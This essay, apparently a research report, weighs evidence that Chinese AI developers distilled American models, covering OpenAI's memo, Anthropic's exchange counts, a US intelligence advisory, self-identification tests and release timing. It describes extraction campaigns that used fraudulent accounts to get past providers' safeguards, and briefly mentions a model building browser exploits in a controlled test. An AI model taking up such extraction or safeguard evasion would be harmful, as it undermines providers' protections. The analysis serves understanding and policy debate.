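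Taipei Times, which carried Bloomberg's account of OpenAI's memo, reports that distillation had persisted despite the company's efforts to stop it, and that some of it came from Russia. Mahmood quotes a passage about suspicious behaviour by "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. According to OpenAI, these users also had its models filter data and stand in for human raters.

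OpenAI can see which accounts use its service and what they ask for, but it can't see DeepSeek's training runs. Neither of the memo's two key sentences gives a number of requests or identifies a DeepSeek model trained on the outputs. The memo is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek employees collected outputs, but weaker evidence of what they did with them.

### DeepSeek's account of its data

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the memo. The closest thing to a reply is in the R1 paper, where Guo and colleagues say that answers from OpenAI's models got into their base model's training data unintentionally, through ordinary web pages.

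This account and OpenAI's memo could both be true. The paper covers models that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025, whereas the memo is largely about what DeepSeek did later, while working on their successors. DeepSeek could have told the truth about R1 and still have distilled OpenAI's models afterwards. It could also have trained R1 on a good deal of OpenAI's output by collecting web pages, without querying a model.

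Mahmood cites the same paper as evidence that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's models, using it to support his estimate that DeepSeek's researchers originally "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples". The paper does describe thousands of worked examples, but it doesn't attribute them to OpenAI's models. Mahmood is therefore guessing where the examples came from, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check his estimate.

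### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published much more specific accusations. Its figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax come from a blog post of 23 February 2026. Its figure for Alibaba comes from a letter of 10 June to two senators, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's stated link to the company |
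|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | The letter describes the operators as affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory |

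Anthropic says it has high confidence in the first three attributions, and that other companies in the industry saw some of the same actors on their platforms. It has described this evidence but has not published the logs, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

The Alibaba figure shows why counting is difficult. Anthropic says the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The total averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which an ordinary customer could easily make. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times to target the same narrow skill. The total depends on which requests Anthropic judges to be part of the pattern.

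Such a judgement could make the count too high or too low. Anthropic says one network of resold accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so it may have counted some ordinary use by mistake. Its figures also leave out any campaign it didn't detect and any distillation of other companies' models. SCSP describes the counts as unverified allegations from the provider and notes that they cover different periods. It gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, apparently by adding the Alibaba figure to Anthropic's rounded 16 million for the other three companies.

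Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It sells models that compete with the accused companies' models, and it supports American export controls on chips. In the February post, it argues that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take it as a sign that the controls don't work. The June letter went to the leading members of the Senate Banking Committee ahead of a hearing on AI. Anthropic's interests are a reason to separate what it observed from what it concludes about Chinese progress, though they don't make the counts false.

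MiniMax is the best-documented case, because Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, which people often cite as a sign of distillation, though a company that only used Claude to write software might also move to a better model that quickly. The match between the campaign and MiniMax's product plans is harder to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic gave no dates that would let others check it.

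Anthropic named more laboratories in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDEZ reports that Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China, including the electronics company Xiaomi, and called the Alibaba-linked campaign the largest. One of the distillation cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable or Mythos class. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

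### Denials and other replies

Most of the public replies have come from officials and commentators rather than the accused companies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

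Tian is right that the technique is common, but Anthropic's counts could still be correct. When the White House accused Chinese companies in April 2026, China's embassy denied it more plainly, calling the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official, so it is also one side's version.

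Critics outside China have mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This criticism is about fairness and doesn't make the alleged campaigns less likely to have happened.

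Whether a follower had permission also has little bearing on the size of the lag. A student model learns as much from answers its developer obtained legitimately as from answers obtained through a false account. Permission matters legally and affects the leader's ability to cut off access, but a follower with permission could depend on the leader just as heavily.

### What Chinese documents describe

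Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers, who had no reason to falsely accuse their own projects. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's version of the report describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

In a paper from November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on o1's answers. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for companies with more advanced models to make breakthroughs.

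Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. This shows that people at a leading Chinese developer trained models on a rival's outputs. But these were small models, and OpenAI had first released GPT-4 two years earlier. A project that can use a teacher model that old doesn't have to wait for the leader's next release.

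The papers don't show whether Alibaba's main products used the same data. Academic and industrial researchers publish many experiments that never become part of a commercial model. The government documents promote distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

### The American government's accusations

American officials made increasingly specific accusations during 2026. In a White House memorandum of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil leading American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he thought the campaigns let foreign companies appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot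 and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies the State Department had named. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The advisory also lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

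The advisory could be important independent confirmation, because intelligence agencies can find out things that companies can't. But it isn't clear how much of its information the agencies gathered themselves. Anthropic says it shares technical evidence of distillation with the authorities. If the agencies relied mainly on such evidence, treating the advisory as separate confirmation of the companies' claims would partly count the same evidence twice.

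The agencies also claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop, they infer this from the scale of the distillation. That inference is weak, since the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much its model improved.

### Models that give a rival's name

Other evidence comes from the follower's finished model. Mahmood says DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. People make the same argument about models that call themselves Claude.

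A language model has no direct knowledge of who built it, so when a user asks which model it is, it produces an answer that fits its training data. Since ChatGPT's launch, people have posted many conversations online in which an AI model identifies itself as ChatGPT. A new model trained on those pages may give the same answer if it hasn't had enough training to give its own name. DeepSeek's statement about its web data would explain V3's behaviour equally well.

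A simple calculation shows how little such an answer can tell us. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(rival's name | distilled) / P(rival's name | web text only).

Suppose the odds are even that a developer deliberately distilled a rival's model. Suppose also that 40 percent of distilled models would identify themselves as the rival's, compared with 20 percent of models trained on the rival's outputs only through web data. These figures are invented. If the developer's model identifies itself as the rival's, the odds of distillation rise to two to one, a probability of 67 percent. If the web contains so many of the rival's answers that 35 percent of models that weren't deliberately distilled would do the same, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

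A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model was not distilled. In the first case, a model that gives its own name still has a 43 percent chance of having been distilled. Developers can easily remove a rival's name from their training data or teach the model its own name afterwards, so the companies that distil most carefully may leave the fewest signs.

When little of Claude's writing was online, a model calling itself Claude was probably better evidence that it had been trained on Claude's outputs than it is now. Programmers now publish a lot of AI-written code and documentation, some of it labelled with the model's name. A developer may also have trained on an open-weight model whose makers had used Claude. Its own model could then pick up the name even though the developer had never sent Claude a request.

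Similarity of style raises the same difficulties. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, mentions claims by some developers that DeepSeek's updated R1 of 2025 drew on Google's Gemini. An analyst can look for this kind of influence by giving several models the same prompts and comparing how often they use particular words and phrases. If two models share many unusual habits, one may have been trained on the other's output, but both may also have been trained on the same web pages or on data their developers bought from the same supplier.

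If a follower's model suddenly picked up a habit that first appeared in a rival's release a month earlier, that would be stronger evidence of training on the rival's outputs, because the follower would have had little time to get the habit from web pages. Evidence would be stronger still if the model reproduced reasoning that the rival hides from users, since such reasoning rarely appears online. But an analyst would need to know when the follower collected its data, and companies seldom disclose that.

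Even conclusive evidence that a follower copied a leader's style would not show that the follower had gained much ability, because a name or a turn of phrase is among the easiest things for a student model to learn. In a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, student models learned to sound like ChatGPT but did no better on broad tests than before.

### From queries to better models

To show that distillation shortened a follower's lag, we would have to show that the follower queried a rival's model, that it trained on the outputs, and that this training made its final model more capable. The evidence gets weaker with each successive claim. The table gives rough grades to the evidence for the four companies in Anthropic's counts.

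| Company | Queried a rival's model? | Trained on the outputs? | Improved the final model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Very likely | Likely | Unknown, but Claude probably contributed little |
| Moonshot | Very likely | Likely | Unknown |
| MiniMax | Very likely | Very likely | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Alibaba | Yes for older OpenAI models, likely for Claude | Yes for small research models, likely for its products | Unknown |

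The evidence that followers queried leaders' models is strong because it comes from several sources. Two American companies say they traced accounts to employees of Chinese developers, and Alibaba's researchers have described in print their own use of OpenAI's models. Toner opposes making policy as if Chinese progress rested only on theft, but she too finds the evidence of distillation strong (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The exact counts are less certain because they depend on each provider's judgement about its own traffic.

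Training is harder to prove. The requests are the best clue, because few ordinary customers need thousands of answers with the reasoning written out, or grades for another model's attempts. But developers may collect far more data than they use, as Guha and colleagues did when they compared sources of questions. A company that collected millions of Claude's answers may have discarded many of them, or used them only to compare Claude with its own model.

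*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher measures against the practice, argues that the companies' behaviour makes up for some of the missing evidence. It reasons that these are competent firms in a fiercely competitive market, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to keep distilling if it didn't help. This is a reasonable argument that the companies expect some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is, since even a small improvement may be worth the price of the queries.

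CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. It argues that China has few companies that supply expert-written data and training environments, so developers may get such material from American models. They might also buy it abroad, as AI Proem's account of labelled data resold to Chinese developers suggests.

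CNAS acknowledges that outsiders can't measure distillation's effect on capability, because they have neither the Chinese developers' models nor the distilled data. Even if they had both, the training runs for a proper comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Differences between benchmarks are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because technical skills are easier to distil or because the companies chose to focus their limited computing power on commercially useful skills.

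Other accusers make similar concessions. Mahmood says in his testimony that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" distilling American models, but later admits it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up that development. Toner thinks distillation provides at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly.

DeepSeek is the most famous case. The company almost certainly queried American models, since Anthropic traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and OpenAI linked others to DeepSeek employees. The evidence that it trained on the answers is weaker, though its prompts to Claude asked for reasoning and grades, which suggests that it did. The evidence that its models became much more capable as a result is weaker still. Anthropic attributes only about one in 300 of the exchanges it counted to DeepSeek, and nearly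 90 times as many to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Training on those answers would teach a model what to avoid saying but would hardly make it more capable.

CNAS argues that even a third of the outputs that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax took would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for R1's fine-tuning data. But the companies did not take equal shares, and on the same assumptions about the length of each exchange, DeepSeek's share comes to less than 4 billion tokens.

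A small number of exchanges could still have helped, because a few thousand good examples greatly improved DeepSeek's base model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may also have taken much more from OpenAI than from Anthropic, or used Claude through accounts that Anthropic never found. Anthropic did not say when the 150,000 exchanges took place, so they may be unrelated to R1, the model that started the dispute.

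## Do release dates and access limits reveal dependence?

Outsiders cannot trace a rival's answers into a finished model, but the timing of releases gives some indirect evidence of dependence. If the earlier algebra is right, when a leader holds its models longer before release, a dependent follower's measured lag stays the same and an independent follower's shrinks. A dependent follower should also slow down when it loses access to the leader's models. In 2026 the leaders withheld some models and tightened access to others, but chip rules, benchmarks and the leaders' own pace changed in the same year, so it is hard to tell what caused any change in the followers' lags.

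### Two explanations for a steady lag

In his brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood attributes the steady lag of Chinese models since early 2025 to a cycle of distillation and release. He adds that the American lead might be "far larger than seven months" without distillation, because China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to compete.

Mahmood's chart uses scores from the ECI, which Epoch AI compiles. Epoch AI had explained the same pattern differently nine days earlier, in April 2026. It guessed that the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant because the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has too. As in the earlier example, a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's computing power can trail by a fixed number of months without copying anything.

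Epoch AI calls this a weak guess, and the data behind it are poor. The gap in computing power between individual training runs has grown somewhat. Total budgets would be a better measure, but few companies publish them. The best models don't always take the most computing power to train, and reasoning models brought an unusually large jump in efficiency while companies were still working out how to build them.

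Even the size of the ratio is uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites an estimate that a leading American company has over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. If computing power doubles every six months, these ratios correspond to lags of about 17 and 31 months, both far longer than any average lag that analysts have measured.

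A stable ratio can therefore explain why the lag is steady, but it doesn't explain why the lag is so short. We can add the missing piece to the same simple calculation. Let *R* be the leader's advantage in computing power, *E* the extra efficiency that the follower gets from distillation or anything else that helps it more than the leader, and *T* the doubling time. The lag is then

L = T log₂(R / E).

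With T = 6 months and R = 10, the lag is 20 months if E = 1 and about seven months if E = 4.5. An E of 4.5 is close to the several-fold saving that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to distillation. But E could also include copied techniques and the follower's own inventions, and a saving that applied only to the final training run would shorten the lag much less. Mahmood and Epoch AI could both be partly right if computing power keeps the lag steady and distillation keeps it short.

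To separate the two explanations, we would need one cause to change while the other stayed the same. If R doubled and access to the leaders' models did not change, the lag would grow by six months under the compute explanation. In a pure distillation cycle, it would grow only by the extra time the follower needed for training. If leaders instead held their models longer before release and R did not change, the true lag would grow for a follower in a distillation cycle but not for one limited only by computing power.

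In a distillation cycle, a follower should match each important American release after roughly the same interval. Yet Chinese developers took nine months to surpass OpenAI's o3, within the period Mahmood describes as consistent, but only 4.4 months to match GPT-5.4 Pro in July 2026, three months after he published his brief. Moonshot seems to follow its own schedule. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives six months as Moonshot's usual interval between major models. American companies release new models much more often. Moonshot could still train each model on whatever teacher models are available at the time, but its release dates don't look like quick responses to particular American releases.

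Export controls don't restrict the chip supply of American developers of open-weight models, so they offer a comparison, though an imperfect one. In a podcast from early December 2026, transcribed on radio.dk, Lambert said that the best Chinese open models had been four to six months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure, and the best American open models eight to nine. Chinese developers' freer use of closed American models as teachers might account for some of this difference. However, the difference may mainly reflect that China's strongest developers publish their weights, while the richest American companies keep their best models closed.

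American officials put more weight on distillation than Epoch AI does. An official familiar with the July 2026 talks in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

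The official's claim also differs from Mahmood's, because a cycle of constant length can explain a constant lag but not, by itself, a shrinking one. For distillation to have narrowed the gap, followers must have begun to distil more, faster or better. Anthropic's count for Moonshot did rise, from 3.4 million exchanges in February to over 23 million in September, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). But better detection would also raise the count, and the two figures may not cover periods of equal length.

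### Which models could have taught Kimi K3?

A model cannot learn from a teacher that became available too late to be used in its training. Lambert therefore rules out Claude Fable 5 as a teacher for both Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The dates support him. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so it had at most three weeks to use Fable 5's answers. Post-training took nine to 30 days for Olmo 3, but Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Moonshot might have added some of Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of training, but they are unlikely to explain much of the result.

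Many other American models came out early enough to have taught Kimi K3.

| Possible teacher | Release | Time before Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 161 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 133 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77 to 106 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Late May 2026 | About 49 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 37 days |

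Kimi K3's ECI score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and Moonshot had more than four months to learn from either model. Kimi K3's overall performance could therefore depend entirely on American releases. If Moonshot learned a lot from GPT-5.4 Pro, its response time and holding period together came to at most 133 days. The test provides evidence against dependence only in the few fields where Kimi K3 matched Fable 5, such as writing fast code for graphics chips.

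Teachers can be much older than the models in the table. AsiaOne describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 21 months earlier. If the newest models are often not the best teachers, as Lambert suspects, ruling out Fable 5 removes a candidate that Moonshot might not have chosen anyway.

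He does think Fable 5 could help later models. A sudden improvement in autumn 2026, in skills where Fable 5 was unusually good, would have fitted that expectation. It would be weak evidence unless someone also examined the training data, because reinforcement learning can also produce sudden improvements in skills that a computer can check.

### Do stronger rivals lead to stronger models?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) is a statistical study of many releases. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Much like a chess player's rating, a model's rating rises when it beats strong opponents. The full dataset covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

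For this analysis, Raman and colleagues kept 12 developers that had replaced their top-rated model at least four times. This gave them 106 replacements, each rated in eight categories such as mathematics, coding and creative writing, for a total of 848 observations. They first found that a developer improves more where it is further behind its best rival. A gap that is 10 points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

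One might take this as a sign that developers copy whoever is ahead. But a developer can be far behind in a category either because its rival is unusually strong there or because its own previous model was unusually weak. The first regression cannot tell these apart. Leaving out the other terms, it has the form

new − old = β (rival − old),

which is the same as

new = β × rival + (1 − β) × old.

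With β = 0.48, the equation automatically gives the rival's rating a weight of 0.48 and the developer's own previous rating a weight of 0.52. Raman and colleagues therefore ran a second regression that estimates the two weights separately:

new = α + λ + ρ × old + δ × rival + ε.

α is the developer's usual performance in that category, λ is the effect of the calendar quarter, and ε is the remainder. The estimate of ρ is 0.363, and that of δ is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116 and a 95 percent interval from about −0.31 to 0.15. With the developer's previous model held fixed, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. Developers mostly recovered in categories where their own previous models had been weak.

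This seems to count against the theory that followers depend on leaders. If a follower's new model simply rose to its best rival's level, δ would be close to 1. Imitation should also be easy to find on LM Arena, because student models easily pick up a teacher's style and voters respond to style.

But the regression uses the best rival's rating from just before the new model became its developer's top-rated one. That rival may be too recent to have supplied any training data for the new model, as the dates for Kimi K3 and Fable 5 illustrate. A test for distillation would have to use the rivals available several months earlier, when the developer was collecting data.

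The term for the calendar quarter causes another problem. Suppose the leaders release much better models in the spring, and every follower uses them to gain 40 points in the summer. The regression attributes those 40 points to the summer, because all the followers gained them together. It can detect an effect only from differences between rivals within a quarter, for instance when the best mathematics model is far above its usual level and the best coding model isn't.

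The second regression also pools all 12 developers, so the average could be close to zero even if a few followers depended heavily on their rivals. Raman and colleagues were studying how leaderboards shape competition, and they make no causal claim. Their result is a good reason not to assume that every developer that catches up did so by copying, but it provides very little evidence about how much Moonshot or Z.ai needs Claude.

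### What happened when Anthropic held Mythos back?

A model held back for a long time before general release is a better test, and Claude Mythos Preview was held back for a fairly long time. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic released it on 7 April only to selected organisations. The nearest thing to a general release was Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably made from Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview.

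Measured lags did not lengthen in the following months. Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 months in July, compared with an average of seven for earlier Chinese models, and the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber skills fell to between four and seven months. A longer holding period shortens an independent follower's measured lag, so these figures might suggest independence. But Kimi K3's lag is not evidence of how followers respond to a withheld model, because it is measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March, a date that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not affect.

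The relevant date is when a follower matches Mythos Preview itself, whose ECI scaling01 estimated at 161. If the follower depended fully on public releases and responded to Fable 5 in 133 days, as quickly as Moonshot might have responded to GPT-5.4 Pro, it would release a matching model around 20 October. scaling01's extrapolation from past Chinese progress instead gives the last week of December, with a range from late October to the following April. These dates are about ten weeks apart, less than the uncertainty in either. The extrapolation also doesn't describe an independent follower, because the earlier Chinese models in the trend may have benefited from distillation.

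Anthropic was not the only possible source. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and the AI Security Institute treats it and Mythos Preview as having brought the same kind of jump in cyber skills. A follower that wanted those skills could have drawn on GPT-5.5 from its release, even while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fits this account. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news item from 17 August, reports the company's comparison with a later Mythos model. If accurate, the comparison would mean that a follower had matched one of Anthropic's most capable models within months. However, the cyber index that Mantell and Stewart cite places GLM-5.3 slightly below GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 still showed real skill in a controlled test by Epoch AI, where it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each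 by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after GPT-5.5 and came close to its level, as one would expect if it had learned from GPT-5.5. But a developer working independently could have reached the same level at the same time, so the case does not show whether GLM-5.3 depended on GPT-5.5.

Followers have also begun to hold models back. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety for such a delay before. If the practice spreads, the follower's holding period *k* will grow, and measured lags for open-weight models will lengthen even if Chinese research doesn't slow down.

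Another test began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. At Kimi K3's pace, followers wouldn't show any response until spring. Even then, the result will be hard to interpret, because Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until January, which changes its own progress as well as its holding period. Followers can also still use models from companies that haven't paused.

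### GLM-5.5 and the loss of teachers

Blocking a follower's access tests dependence more directly than watching how the follower responds to an unreleased model. On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

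Constantin cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot had then started distilling models from Google and Meta, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy and the latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

This is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese developers depend on American models in practice. People close to the companies say that access became harder and that this slowed the work. But the evidence is thin, because the claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous person, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. Employees may also prefer to blame American companies rather than their own mistakes. And GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. Projects of that size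 often run late for ordinary technical reasons.

The reported effect is also modest. Before accounting for the new chip rules, Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards accounted for part of a delay of a month or two. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times its size, whereas a fully dependent developer would have stopped improving once it lost access to its teacher models.

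However, neither company lost all its teachers, so the episode can't show how a follower would manage without any. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so a developer that switched to it gave up little in general capability. A block by OpenAI and Anthropic therefore mostly shows how hard it is to switch to another teacher. Switching seems to take some time, perhaps because a developer has to rebuild its prompts and check how well the new teacher suits its student.

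Followers can also keep using answers they collected earlier. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can save the useful examples from an expensive query and reuse them. A developer with a large store of old answers may hardly notice a block at first, and then find its data increasingly out of date. If so, the delays of November 2026 understate the eventual effect.

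### Separating safeguards from chips

On 19 November, a few days before the Reuters report, an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German AI site, anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if that data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. The developers of Olmo 3 used 1,024 H100s to train a model about one hundredth the size of GLM-5.5. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent from several smaller data centres, but coordinating a large training run across them would be difficult.

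The dates help to separate the effect of this rule from that of the safeguards. GLM-5.5 was already late, or about to be, when the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly be the main reason it missed November. Z.ai's sources blame the rule for a possible second delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The evidence about dependence therefore comes mainly from the first delay, though the rule could have contributed to that delay too if data centres started turning Chinese customers away before it applied.

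Moonshot is also more exposed to the chip rule than Z.ai. Moonshot trains its models on computing power it rents abroad, and KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Both companies face the same safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Kimi K4 falls much further behind its original schedule than GLM-5.5 does, the chip rule is the more likely cause. Similar delays would point to the safeguards or another shared problem.

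Moonshot estimates that if it lost all access to computing power abroad, the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. In the simple calculation above, losing half its computing power would delay a developer by six months. Moonshot's estimate fits Epoch AI's view that computing power decides who can compete better than it fits the idea that distillation is the core of Moonshot's strategy. But the estimate assumes a complete loss of foreign computing power, whereas the safeguards have cut off only some of Moonshot's teacher models.

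### Why did the gap look so wide in December?

In July 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

By December, American models held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model was twelfth with 47. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur published on 6 December, names that model as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days later, Huxiu named MiniMax-M4, with the same score and rank. Huxiu also reported that the best Chinese model had been only four points behind in January.

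Part of the change came from the index itself, so the change does not by itself show that the safeguards worked or that Chinese developers could not keep up without American teacher models. Artificial Analysis revised the index at the end of October, adding real software projects, scientific research tasks and harder reasoning problems. According to Huxiu, non-public questions now make up 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent. Qi points out that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version.

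Chinese models had done worse on private tests well before anyone tightened access, so revising the index this way would have widened the measured gap even if nothing else had changed. Qi considers the new index fairer and thinks it exposes weaknesses that older tests missed. If Qi is right, the January figure of four points understated the gap, and part of the apparent increase since then already existed in January.

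We can avoid most of this problem by comparing scores only within the new version. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. That six-point increase is a real change in relative performance. The other eight points, from four in January to 12 at the start of the new version, combine the effect of the new tests with whatever happened between January and October. Since the two versions use different scales, we can't tell how much of the eight points came from each.

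Most of the six points came from the leaders' progress. American companies released several new flagships in quick succession, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart and colleagues say is above the earlier trend. The record had been 158.6 on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The record rose by about 15 points in eight months, or at least 22 points a year, up from 14 previously.

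METR, an independent evaluator of AI, has also found an acceleration. According to Qi's summary, it estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate is quite uncertain, but METR thinks the main cause is probably the company's use of its own AI for research. If so, the leaders would have pulled ahead in points even if followers had kept access to all their teacher models.

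Faster progress can widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. At 14 ECI points a year, a lag of 4.4 months equals about five points. At 22 points a year, the same lag equals about eight, so reports of a wider gap in points and an unchanged lag in months can both be correct. Lambert estimated a lag of four to six months in early December, when the rankings already looked unequal, but his estimate was no higher than those from the summer.

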